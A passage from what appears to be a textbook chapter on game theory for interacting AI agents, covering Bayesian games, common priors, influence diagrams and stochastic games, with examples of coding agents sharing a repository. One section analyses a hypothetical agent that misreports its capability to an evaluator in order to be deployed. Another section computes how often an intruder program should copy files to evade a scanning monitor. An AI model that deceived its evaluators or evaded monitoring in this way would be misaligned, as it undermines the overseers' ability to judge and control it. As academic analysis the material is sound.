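Behavioural strategies are even shorter, with six probabilities per player, but they are harder to optimise. The chance that the first player checks and then calls is a product of two of its own probabilities, so its expected payoff is not linear in them. In the sequence form, that product is itself a variable. The first player's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two players' weights and $A$ is the table of payoffs multiplied by the chances of the deals. Only 30 entries of $A$ can be nonzero. One can then find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game by solving a linear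 program whose size is proportional to that of the tree.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the game. With 13 cards instead of three, each player would have $2^{26}$ pure strategies, about 67 million, but only 53 sequences. The coding agent that checks ten facts about the repository before choosing Push or Yield has $2^{1024}$ pure strategies and 2,049 sequences. In the computational experiments in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman found that only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games, even after they merged equivalent strategies in the table. The regret-based solvers behind the strongest poker programs also avoid the full table by working through the tree one information set at a time.

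### Is the table enough?

The sequence form makes the game tree easier to compute with than the payoff table. Game theorists have argued about whether the payoff table leaves out anything that should matter to a rational player.

The best argument for the table is that one decision problem can be drawn as many different trees. Adding a commit message that B can't see made an empty threat subgame perfect, but it is hard to see why such a message should affect what rational agents do. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, therefore required a solution to satisfy *invariance*, which means that it stays the same when the tree is redrawn in this way. They also required it to respect backward induction and the repeated removal of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Removing dominated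 strategies eliminates the small patch, which earns A less than a rewrite whatever B does. Without the patch, B has no reason to push back. Kohlberg and Mertens found that a solution can meet all three conditions if it is a set of equilibria instead of a single one, and proved that every game has such a set.

The table can also reveal empty threats, though they are harder to see there than in the tree. In the repository table with four columns, "B does the opposite" earns B as much as the threat "B always pushes" if A yields, and more if A pushes. More generally, Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a *proper equilibrium* of a table yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. Roger Myerson had defined proper equilibrium from the table alone, by assuming that players are much less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff.

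Selten took the opposite view in 1975, arguing that the normal form is inadequate because it does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. For example, the four-column table could equally describe a simultaneous game in which B has four actions, and "always pushes" would then not be a threat. His remedy was an "agent normal form", a table that treats each information set as a separate player with the original player's payoffs.

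Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, raise a further difficulty. The case for the table usually concerns the *reduced* normal form, which merges strategies that give everyone the same payoffs whatever the other players do. They consider a game in which player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 chooses again, so that play can unfold in four ways. Player 1's two plans that stop at once are equivalent, and merging them leaves a table with three rows and two columns. No tree with only four courses of play has exactly this table, so a reader of the reduced table cannot reconstruct the order of events without knowing which strategies were merged. This argument applies to tables that list courses of play. If a table lists only payoffs, a tree of simultaneous choices can always reproduce it, so the result does not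 refute Kohlberg and Mertens on how rational players should choose when the payoffs are given.

The case for invariance is weaker for learned agents because it relies on players recognising that two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose B can't see A's move, and A starts training by choosing at random from its list of actions. If the list is Push and Yield, B earns 2 on average whether it pushes or yields. If the list has Yield and two versions of Push that differ only in the commit message, A pushes two-thirds of the time, and B earns an average of 5/3 by yielding and 4/3 by pushing. The reduced table is the same in both cases, but with the longer list B does better by yielding early in training, which could move the pair towards the equilibrium that A prefers.

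## Bayesian games: private information and beliefs

In all the games so far, each player knew the others' payoffs, but coding agents that work for different developers usually don't know each other's. A player has *imperfect information* if it hasn't seen all the earlier moves, and *incomplete information* if it doesn't know some feature of the game itself, such as another player's payoffs. Bayesian games turn incomplete information into imperfect information, which game trees can already describe.

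### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose coding agents A and B don't know each other's payoffs. A's best choice depends on what it believes about B's payoffs. But B's choice depends on what B believes about A's payoffs, so A also needs a belief about that belief, then one about what B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with incomplete information.

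Harsanyi avoided the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs by adding a chance move to the start of the game. This move gives each player a *type*, which contains everything the player knows that some other player may not, including facts about payoffs and the player's beliefs about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the probabilities with which chance draws the types. This shared distribution is the *common prior*. The players now know the rules completely and lack only the part of the chance move they did not see.

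Harsanyi's example is two firms competing on price. Two chance events determine the firms' costs and finances, and two more determine how much each firm learns about the other. Each firm can therefore be unsure how much its rival knows, although the modeller never writes down beliefs about beliefs. The modeller can also treat uncertainty about which actions a player has as uncertainty about payoffs. If A doesn't know whether B has permission to push, the modeller can give every type of B the action Push, but make its payoff so low for types without permission that they never choose it.

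Formally, a Bayesian game adds to the normal form a set of types $\Theta_i$ for each player and a common prior $p$ over combinations of types, and lets each payoff $u_i(a,\theta)$ depend on the types. A strategy $\pi_i$ gives a distribution over actions for each of the player's types. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every player $i$, every type $\theta_i$ that can occur and every alternative action $b_i$,

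$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\bigl(\pi_i(\theta_i),\pi_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta\bigr)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,u_i\bigl(b_i,\pi_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta\bigr),$$

where $u_i$ stands for the expected payoff if the strategies are mixed. Every type of every player must be best-responding, given what it can infer from its own type about the others. That inference matters when types are correlated. If two agents are usually copies of one model with similar instructions, each can treat its own instructions as evidence about the other's.

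### A stubborn agent in the repository

Agent A has its usual payoffs. Agent B is ordinary with probability $q$ and stubborn otherwise. A stubborn B gets 2 instead of 0 when both push, perhaps because its developer would rather settle a conflict by hand than accept A's design. A doesn't know B's type. If B is stubborn, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Stubborn B yields | Stubborn B pushes |
|---|---|---|
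| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pushes** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |

Stubborn B gets a higher payoff from pushing, no matter what A does (4 rather than 3 in one case, 2 rather than 1 in the other). Ordinary B's best response is still the opposite of A's action.

If A yields, both types push. A then earns 1 and would earn 0 by pushing, so this is an equilibrium for every value of $q$. If A pushes, the ordinary type yields and the stubborn type pushes, so B yields with probability $q$. As in the original game, pushing is a best response for A only if B yields at least half the time, so this is an equilibrium only if $q$ is at least 1/2.

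When $q$ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is the one in which A yields. The stubborn type never yields, so B's overall chance of yielding is at most $q$, which is less than one half. When $q$ is above 1/2, there are two more equilibria. In one, A pushes and the ordinary type yields. In the other, which is mixed, A pushes half the time and the ordinary type yields with probability $1/(2q)$, so B's overall chance of yielding is exactly one half.

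An ordinary B benefits from the stubborn agents it might be mistaken for. If they are in the majority, it always gets 4, whereas an agent known to be ordinary might end up with 1. Garrido-Merchán finds a similar effect in a market where weak firms can enter profitably because the incumbent can't tell them from strong ones. He concludes that an agent trained against a population of partners adapts to the mix, so its policy can change with the mix even if every partner stays the same. A developer who trained A mostly against stubborn partners would probably get an agent that yields to everyone.

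Private types also offer another interpretation of mixed strategies. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in payoffs can take the place of deliberate randomisation. Suppose each of two ordinary agents gets a tiny bonus for pushing, equally likely to be positive or negative, that only it knows. In one equilibrium, each agent pushes exactly when its bonus is positive. Neither agent randomises, yet each faces an opponent that yields half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. A deterministic coding agent whose choice depends on details of its private context could look random to others in the same way.

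### What a type can stand for

Garrido-Merchán treats a trained agent's type as whatever that agent, but not the others, receives at the start of an episode. For a language-model agent, this could be a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), private context such as files that only this agent has read, the goal of its *principal* (the person or organisation it acts for), or its capability.

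The principal's goal changes the payoffs. Private context changes beliefs, since the files may contain evidence about the other agents. Capability determines which actions are open to the agent. A system prompt can do any of this, but it can also change behaviour directly, through an instruction such as "always push". The modeller can represent that instruction with payoffs that make pushing dominant, as for the stubborn type. This gives the right prediction in the repository game but may give the wrong one elsewhere. If conflicts lowered payoffs much more, an agent with the stubborn type's payoffs would start to yield, while an agent following the instruction would keep pushing.

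The definition also requires players to know their own types, which is doubtful for capability, since a language model's estimate of its own abilities can be wrong. Harsanyi's model can represent such cases. A player averages over any facts about its payoffs that nobody knows, and one player may know facts about another's payoffs that the other doesn't. If an evaluator has tested an agent and knows its capability better than the agent does, the capability is part of the evaluator's type.

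### Messages and signals

B could try telling A its type. A message is *cheap talk* if it has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't commit the sender to anything. If A yielded whenever B claimed to be stubborn and pushed otherwise, the ordinary type would also claim to be stubborn, to earn 4 instead of 1. Both types of B do better the more likely A is to yield, so in equilibrium all the messages that B is willing to send must leave A equally likely to yield, and the talk has no effect. Talk is much more useful to the two warehouse robots that meet in a corridor, because neither has any reason to lie about which side it will take.

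In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed communication between agents whose interests differ only partly. Suppose B knows what share of a function its task requires, while A knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B sends a message, and A then decides how much of the function to leave to B. A wants to leave exactly the share required, but B wants 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the distance between the share A leaves and the share it wants. B can't credibly report precise figures, because if A took them at face value, B would add 0.1 to each.

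B can still report credibly whether its requirement is small or large, with the boundary at 0.3. A responds to "small" with 0.15 and to "large" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If B requires exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between A's responses, so it is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers to report "small" if its requirement is below 0.3 and "large" if it is above. No equilibrium of this example distinguishes more than two ranges. If B wanted an extra 0.25 or more, its messages would convey nothing, and as the extra share shrinks towards zero, the possible number of ranges grows without limit. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in a broad class of such games, equilibrium messages can only sort the facts into a finite number of ranges when interests diverge.

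*Signalling* relies on actions that take effort or resources. Suppose B can post a complete draft of its change beforehand, and A yields to agents that post one and pushes against the rest. Before subtracting the effort of drafting, posting raises the stubborn type's payoff from 2 to 4 and the ordinary type's from 1 to 4. The ordinary type gains more, so A can't use drafts to tell the types apart if drafting lowers both payoffs equally. The signal works only if drafting lowers the stubborn type's payoff by at most 2 and the ordinary type's by at least 3. This could happen if agents become stubborn when they have already written most of the code.

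In this example, an ordinary B wants to hide its type. Garrido-Merchán points out that concealment has no counterpart in single-agent learning. A lone agent may give up some reward to learn about its environment, but it never needs to do so to stop someone else from learning.

Language-model agents can easily write long messages, so most of what they tell a counterpart with different interests is cheap talk. Evidence they cannot fake would be more useful. Suppose the platform could certify B's system prompt on request, and A pushed against any agent it took to be ordinary. The stubborn type would show its prompt to get 4 instead of 2. A could then infer that an agent that showed nothing was ordinary, so the ordinary type could no longer pass as stubborn.

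### The case for a common prior

All of this assumes that A and B agree on $q$. Harsanyi imagined that chance draws the players from populations of candidates, and that an outside observer has only the information the players share. The common prior is this observer's estimate of the probabilities in the draw. Harsanyi accepted that players' beliefs might not fit any common prior. Selten had suggested to him a version of the model that also covers this case, in which every type is a separate player and a lottery decides which of them take part.

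Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued for the common prior assumption. In his view, tastes are personal, but probability estimates can be biased or badly informed, which is why people ask experts for probabilities and not for tastes. He held that rational people can assign different probabilities only if they have had different information. He proved that if players share a prior and each always maximises its expected payoff given its information, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium.

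He also showed how little theory can predict without a common prior. In the following zero-sum game, the numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives the row player 1. But suppose the row player thinks Middle is twice as likely as Right whenever it chooses Centre, and half as likely as Right whenever it chooses Bottom. The column player has the opposite beliefs about how their choices are correlated. Each then expects to win 3, although the game is zero-sum, and neither wants to change its action.

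### The case against

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, a question Aumann had also raised. In his view, perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors is that they rule out public disagreement, even though apparently rational people disagree openly all the time. Aumann had proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then the probabilities are equal.

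In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul questions what the prior means. It could be a belief the players actually held before they had any private information, but Gul considers this reading distinctly un-Bayesian, and it also gives players beliefs about their own future actions. The model could instead be just a compact record of what the players now believe about one another. In that case there was no earlier stage, so it is meaningless to say that the players agreed at it.

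Gul's objection is weaker for agents trained together. If a developer's software draws the agents' types from a fixed distribution at the start of every training episode, the earlier stage exists and the distribution is literally a common prior.

Agents from different developers have no such shared starting point. Suppose A's training leads it to expect an ordinary partner with probability 80%, while B's training leads it to expect that agents like A put that probability at 20%. A pushes because it expects an ordinary B to yield. An ordinary B expects A to yield, so it pushes too, and they collide even though each responded sensibly to its own beliefs.

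A defender of common priors could reply that the two agents have different information, because training data are evidence. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues similarly that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If an agent accepts that it could as easily have ended up with the other's prior, for reasons unrelated to the truth, it has no good reason to favour its own. But training can also shift a model's beliefs in ways that aren't evidence, for example by rewarding confident answers. To correct for that, each agent would have to know a lot about the other's training, which seems unlikely for competing products. The common prior is easier to defend for copies of one model. Hédoin (2016) proposes basing the assumption on symmetric reasoning, in which each player takes the others to reason as it does, and copies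 have better grounds for this than most players.

Some predictions don't need a common prior. If A believes that $q$ is below 1/2, it yields regardless of what it expects an ordinary B to do, so B's beliefs are irrelevant. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* likewise argues that some outcomes are ruled out even when priors differ, and looks for results that hold without a common prior.

### A space of all possible beliefs

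Harsanyi's types replaced the endless hierarchy of beliefs, which raises the question of whether they can represent every hierarchy. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that they can. Their construction starts with all possible beliefs about the payoffs. The next level contains all possible beliefs about the payoffs and the other players' first-level beliefs, and so on upwards. Keeping only the sequences whose levels are consistent with one another produces the *universal type space*. For two players and a set $S$ of possible payoff functions, it satisfies

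$$T_1 \cong \Delta(S \times T_2), \qquad T_2 \cong \Delta(S \times T_1),$$

where $\Delta$ means "all probability distributions over". Each type of player 1 thus corresponds to exactly one belief about the payoffs and player 2's type. Nothing in the construction requires a common prior.

A common prior puts almost no restriction on the lower levels of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. If the players' priors differ but rule out the same possibilities, then for any finite number of levels, some model with a common prior gives the same beliefs at all of them. An agent that reasons through only three or four levels could not tell the two models apart. Real agents presumably reason through only finitely many levels, and *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's type spaces to such players.

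### Agents that disagree about the game

Agents can disagree about more than probabilities, and one agent may even rule out the game actually being played. Researchers have modelled this with *multi-agent influence diagrams*, which represent a game as a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before deciding, and the other arrows show dependencies. In the repository game, B's type would have arrows to B's decision and B's payoff but none to A's decision, because A does not observe B's type. These diagrams are equivalent to game trees but usually more compact.

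A standard multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) assumes that all agents know the game it describes. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. It uses *subjective* diagrams, each of which contains a game and, for every agent, a probability distribution over subjective diagrams. One of the diagrams is the true one. Because the diagrams can refer to themselves and one another, two can be enough to represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

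The example is a hypothetical AI agent under evaluation. Its capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it reports either high or low. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 if not. The evaluator is testing honesty and can see the true capability. It gets 1 for deploying an honest agent, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. But the agent is certain that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the evaluator sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying a low-capability agent and −5 for deploying a high-capability one. It is also certain that the evaluator shares this view of the game.

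In the game that the agent imagines, always reporting low capability is part of an equilibrium. The evaluator would deploy the agent, since the expected payoff of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ is higher than the 0 from not deploying. In the real game, the evaluator catches the lie whenever capability is high and refuses to deploy. The agent's average payoff is 0.8, while honest reporting would have given it 1. The two players' strategies together are not an equilibrium of either game.

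No common prior can produce these beliefs. The agent gives the true game a probability of zero in every case in the model, so a common prior would have to do the same, but the evaluator is certain that this game is the true one. The result about finite levels doesn't apply here either, because it requires the players to rule out the same possibilities.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games have Nash equilibria under standard finiteness and perfect-recall conditions, but they consider the concept too weak for these games. The evaluator assigns zero probability to the imagined game, so an equilibrium can have the evaluator do anything in that game, even choose at random. The agent must then best-respond to random choices by an evaluator it believes is rational.

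Their alternative, *recursive best response*, cuts the hierarchy off at a finite depth and works upwards. In the example, the bottom level is an assumption that the agent reports truthfully. An imagined evaluator who believed this would deploy the agent only after a report of low capability. The agent expects that and always reports low. The real evaluator predicts this and deploys only when the report is true. The result is plausible, but it depends on the modeller's choice of bottom level. If the imagined evaluator took the reports to be random, it would deploy the agent whatever the report, for the same expected payoff of 0.4, and the agent would have no reason to prefer lying to telling the truth.

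## Stochastic games: repeated interaction in a changing environment

In the examples so far, the two coding agents meet once, over one function. Agents that share a repository for weeks meet many times, and each merge changes the code they will work on next. A *stochastic game*, or *Markov game*, can describe this. At each step, all the players see the current *state* and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine each player's payoff for that step and the probability of each possible next state.

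Formally, a stochastic game is a tuple

$$G = \bigl(N,\ S,\ (A_i)_{i\in N},\ P,\ (u_i)_{i\in N},\ \gamma\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the joint action $a$, and $u_i(s,a)$ is player $i$'s payoff for the step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later payoffs count for less. Player $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of

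$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,u_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Littman points out that $\gamma$ can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each step, so a game with $\gamma = 1/2$ lasts two steps on average.

A stochastic game with one player is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. A stochastic game with one state is a *repeated game*, in which the players face the same payoff table at every step.

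The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier play. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) note in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that the state must therefore encode everything in the history that still affects payoffs. For a repository, the state could include a half-finished database change as well as the code.

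### A repository that can break

Suppose the coding agents have their usual payoffs at every step, but if both push, the repository breaks permanently and both agents get 0 from then on. The game has two states, working and broken. The broken state is *absorbing*, meaning play never leaves it.

A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state. Let each agent yield with probability $q$ while the repository works, let $V$ be the total payoff each expects from a working repository, and let $\gamma = 1/2$. An agent that yields earns $1 + 2q$ now, and the repository certainly survives. An agent that pushes earns $4q$ now, and the repository survives only if the other agent yields. If the agents randomise in equilibrium, both actions must be worth $V$:

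$$V = 1 + 2q + \tfrac12 V, \qquad V = q\bigl(4 + \tfrac12 V\bigr).$$

The first equation gives $V = 2 + 4q$. Substituting this into the second gives $2q^2 + q - 2 = 0$, so

$$q = \frac{\sqrt{17}-1}{4} \approx 0.78, \qquad V \approx 5.12.$$

If collisions did no lasting damage, the agents could play the one-shot mixed equilibrium at every step, each yielding half the time and earning 2 per step, or 4 in total. The risk of permanent damage makes both better off because it lowers the chance of a collision at each step from 25% to about 5%. The repository owner's penalty for collisions had the same effect earlier. Here the penalty is the loss of all future payoffs, worth $V/2$, or about 2.56. This penalty grows as the agents become more patient, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ each agent yields about 96% of the time.

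The familiar pure equilibria also remain. If one agent always pushes and the other always yields, they earn totals of 8 and 2, and neither gains by switching.

### Shapley's theorem

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. His games had no discount factor but could end at any step, with a positive probability whatever the players did. He proved that such a game has a value from every starting state and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. With discounting, the values are the only solution of

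$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}\Bigl[u(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Bigr],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two players' actions, $u$ is the first player's payoff, and val means the minimax value of the table in brackets.

*Value iteration* finds the solution. It starts with any guess for the value of each state, such as zero. For each state, it then builds a table in which each entry is the immediate payoff plus the discounted guess for the next state. The value of that table becomes the new guess for the state. These steps repeat until the guesses stop changing.

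For example, an intruder program on a server either copies a file or hides at each step, while a monitor either scans or rests. A copied file is worth 2 to the intruder. A scan that finds nothing lowers the monitor's payoff by 1 and, because the game is zero-sum, raises the intruder's by 1. If the monitor scans while the intruder is copying, it catches the intruder and the game ends. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the intruder's table is as follows.

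| | Monitor scans | Monitor rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder copies** | 0, game ends | 2 + V/2 |
| **Intruder hides** | 1 + V/2 | V/2 |

If we first guess $V = 0$, the table's value is 2/3 and the intruder copies a third of the time. Putting $V = 2/3$ back into the table gives 0.933, and repeating this gives 1.044 and then 1.090. The guesses approach 1.123, and the intruder's rate of copying falls to 28% because, if caught, it now also loses the value of the rest of the game.

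*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof. If no entry of a zero-sum table changes by more than some amount, the table's value doesn't change by more than that amount. So if two guesses differ by at most $d$, their tables differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do the next guesses. Repeating this brings all guesses to the same solution.

We still have to show that this solution is the value of the endless game. A shortened version of the game stops after $t$ steps and gives the intruder the computed value of the state it has reached. In this version, playing the optimal mix from each table guarantees the intruder exactly the computed value of the starting state. The shortened game differs from the endless one only in the payoffs after step $t$, whose weight shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

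### Why the method fails when interests are mixed

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that in 1964 Fink extended Shapley's existence result to general-sum games with any number of players. Every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, called a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, but value iteration may not find one.

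The table at each state can have several equilibria, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the rule picks the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. In the one-shot repository game, both pure equilibria have a combined payoff of 5, so changing one entry by 0.01 could change which one the rule picks and move A's payoff from 4 to 1. Small errors in the guesses can therefore grow, whereas in zero-sum games they always shrink.

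The usual methods first compute *Q-values*, the total payoffs from taking each action now and following the given policies afterwards, and then derive a policy from them. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2006) proved that Q-values can contain too little information to derive that policy, even in a game with two states where the players never move at the same time.

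In their example, Player 1 moves in state 1 and Player 2 moves in state 2. The player with the move can keep it, which leaves the state unchanged, or send it to the other player. The discount factor is 3/4.

| Move | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 |
| **Player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 |
| **Player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 |

If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 prefers to send. But then Player 1 prefers to keep, which makes Player 2 prefer to keep too. Player 1 then prefers to send, and the cycle repeats. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players randomize: Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12. Player 2's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4 in this equilibrium, so it is indifferent between them, and the Q-values don't determine how often it should send. It has to send with probability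 5/12 to keep Player 1 indifferent.

Adding 1/4 to Player 1's payoff when Player 1 sends and when Player 2 keeps leaves every equilibrium Q-value the same, but Player 2 must now send with probability 1/2. Therefore, no rule that uses only Q-values can give the equilibrium policy in both games.

Value iteration still produces a useful result here. Starting from zero in the original game, it settles into a repeating schedule of five steps. Player 1 would keep and Player 2 would send in the first step, both would send in the second, Player 1 would send and Player 2 would keep in the third, and both would keep in the last two. Neither player gains by departing from this schedule, which Zinkevich and colleagues call a *cyclic equilibrium*. The players must agree on which step they have reached.

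In thousands of randomly generated games where players took turns, value iteration reached a stationary policy or a short cycle 99.99% of the time. In games with simultaneous moves, one selection rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest games, none of the rules tested reached a stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues also cite evidence of such cycles among pricing programs. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) used a three-player example to show that cycles may be the only equilibria available without discounting.

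### Strategies that use the past

A *history-dependent* strategy can respond to anything that has happened so far. It allows the coding agents to sustain mutual yielding, which is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. For example, both can yield until one of them pushes, after which the agent that pushed always yields and the other always pushes.

An agent that keeps yielding earns 3 per step. One that pushes earns 4 once and 1 per step afterwards. Yielding is at least as good if

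$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ \ge\ 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is at least 1/3. If $\gamma$ is the chance of meeting again, the agents need to expect only one and a half meetings on average. The threat is credible, because the punishing agent earns 4 per step and the punished agent would get nothing by pushing back. This holds whether or not collisions break the repository.

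Whether the agents keep yielding depends on the punishment for pushing. Suppose a push in the breakable repository led instead to the mixed equilibrium worth 5.12. With $\gamma = 1/2$, pushing would earn $4 + 2.56 = 6.56$, while continued yielding earns 6. This threat fails at every discount factor below 1, because the danger of breaking the repository makes the agents so careful in the mixed equilibrium that its payoff is too high to deter pushing.

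A strategy that depends on history needs a record of it. Coding agents could use the repository's commit log, even if they start each session with no memory of the last. If the modeller expands the state to include which agent pushed first, the strategy becomes stationary in the enlarged game. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an agent's memory helps determine which outcomes can be equilibria. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, policies without memory can sustain only mutual defection.

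### The folk theorem

Mutual yielding is one of a huge number of equilibria. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the repository this is 1, because an agent whose partner always pushes can still yield. By the *folk theorem*, if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that they could produce by mixing the cells of the table and that gives each player more than its minimum. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

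UBC's lecture slides *Stochastic Games and Bayesian Games* give a short proof for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. The players cycle through the cells of the table in proportions that give the desired averages. If anyone departs from the cycle, the others hold that player to its minimum forever, so no player gains by departing.

Punishing forever may hurt the punishers too, which makes the threat less credible. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) limited how long the punishment lasts and threatened to punish anyone who fails to carry it out. They proved that with two sufficiently patient players, the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

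The theorem makes equilibrium an even weaker prediction than in the one-shot game. If collisions in the repository do no lasting damage, two patient agents could average 3 each, or 3.75 for one and 1.5 for the other. They could also average 1.1 each, well below the 2 each would get in the one-shot mixed equilibrium.

Cooperation also depends heavily on the discount factor. For the download programs from the beginning, Garrido-Merchán considers strategies that throttle until the other program sends at full speed, and then send at full speed forever. These sustain mutual throttling only if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. *Tit-for-tat*, which copies the other program's last action, needs at least 2/3 because it punishes less. Against tit-for-tat with $\gamma = 0.6$, a program earns 7.5 by always throttling but 7.81 by alternating. If an experimenter finds cooperation at $\gamma = 0.6$ but not at 0.4,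 the difference may be due to the game rather than the learning algorithm.

A known end date can remove cooperation altogether. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, backward induction from the last round leads to defection in every round. The repository game, by contrast, has several equilibria, and Fudenberg and Maskin note that such games can support cooperation even over a few rounds. Suppose the agents meet exactly twice, without discounting, and plan to both yield in the first round and toss a coin in the second to decide who pushes. An agent that pushes in the first round must yield in the second. Following the plan earns $3 + 2.5 = 5.5$ on average, while pushing early earns $4 + 1 = 5$.

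Even a small chance that the other player is irrational can also restore cooperation in long games with a known end, because a rational player may gain by imitating the irrational type. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, depending on the kind of irrationality, even a tiny probability of it can produce any of the folk theorem's payoffs. Adding this doubt to a model therefore doesn't help predict the outcome if the modeller doesn't know which quirks a developer's agent might have.

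Most versions of the folk theorem for stochastic games require the game to be *irreducible*, which means that no single player can prevent play from reaching any given state. The breakable repository is not irreducible, because play can never leave the broken state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto explain that irreversible changes can make a stochastic game behave very differently from a repeated one. For example, two agents that can recover from collisions might punish each other by both pushing for a short time, but in the breakable repository the first such punishment would break the repository permanently.

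Fudenberg and Yamamoto also allow for players who see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions, such as a failed test. They show that the folk theorem still holds in irreducible games if the signals make it statistically possible to tell who deviated. The agents will sometimes punish an innocent partner, so their strategies have to balance deterrence against the losses from false alarms.

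### Hidden states

Coding agents rarely see the whole state. Each may have private files, and none may know where a bug is. A *partially observable stochastic game* adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each combination of observations. A player's strategy then depends on its own history of actions and observations. If all the players also share one payoff, the model is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP.

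Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in module 1 or module 2, and each of two agents privately runs a test that identifies the faulty module 80% of the time. Each then patches one module. They share a payoff of 1 if both patch the faulty module, 0 if both patch the other one, and −1 if they patch different modules and their changes clash. If each follows its own test, they both patch the faulty module 64% of the time and clash 32% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.32. If they ignore the tests and always patch module 1, they average 0.5, the best they can do without communicating. Pooling their results before acting would raise the average to 0.8.

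An agent whose test points to module 2 should patch module 1, even though it correctly believes that the bug is probably in module 2. Its belief about the bug is not enough to choose an action, because the result also depends on what the other agent will do. A belief about the state is always enough in a partially observable problem with one agent, but with several agents, each would also need beliefs about the others' histories, which it has not seen. This is one reason these games are much harder to solve.

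### The standard model and its assumptions

Partially observable stochastic games became the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning partly because they match how researchers build simulators. At each step, the simulator takes one action from every agent and returns an observation and a reward to each. The model also lets researchers reuse single-agent methods. If the other agents follow fixed stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, or a partially observable one if it can't see the state. A University of Queensland textbook chapter notes that independent learning relies on the others' policies staying fixed. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once.

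The model also assumes a fixed set of states. The obvious state for a repository is the full text of its files, but the same text will almost never occur twice, so requiring an agent to act the same way in the same state would hardly constrain it. A modeller can use a coarser state, such as which tests pass, but that may omit something that affects what happens next.

The players and their payoff functions are also fixed. In a real project, agents join and leave, developers replace the model behind an agent, and new instructions can change an agent's goals halfway through a task. The modeller can treat such changes as part of the state, but only by listing the possibilities and their probabilities in advance.

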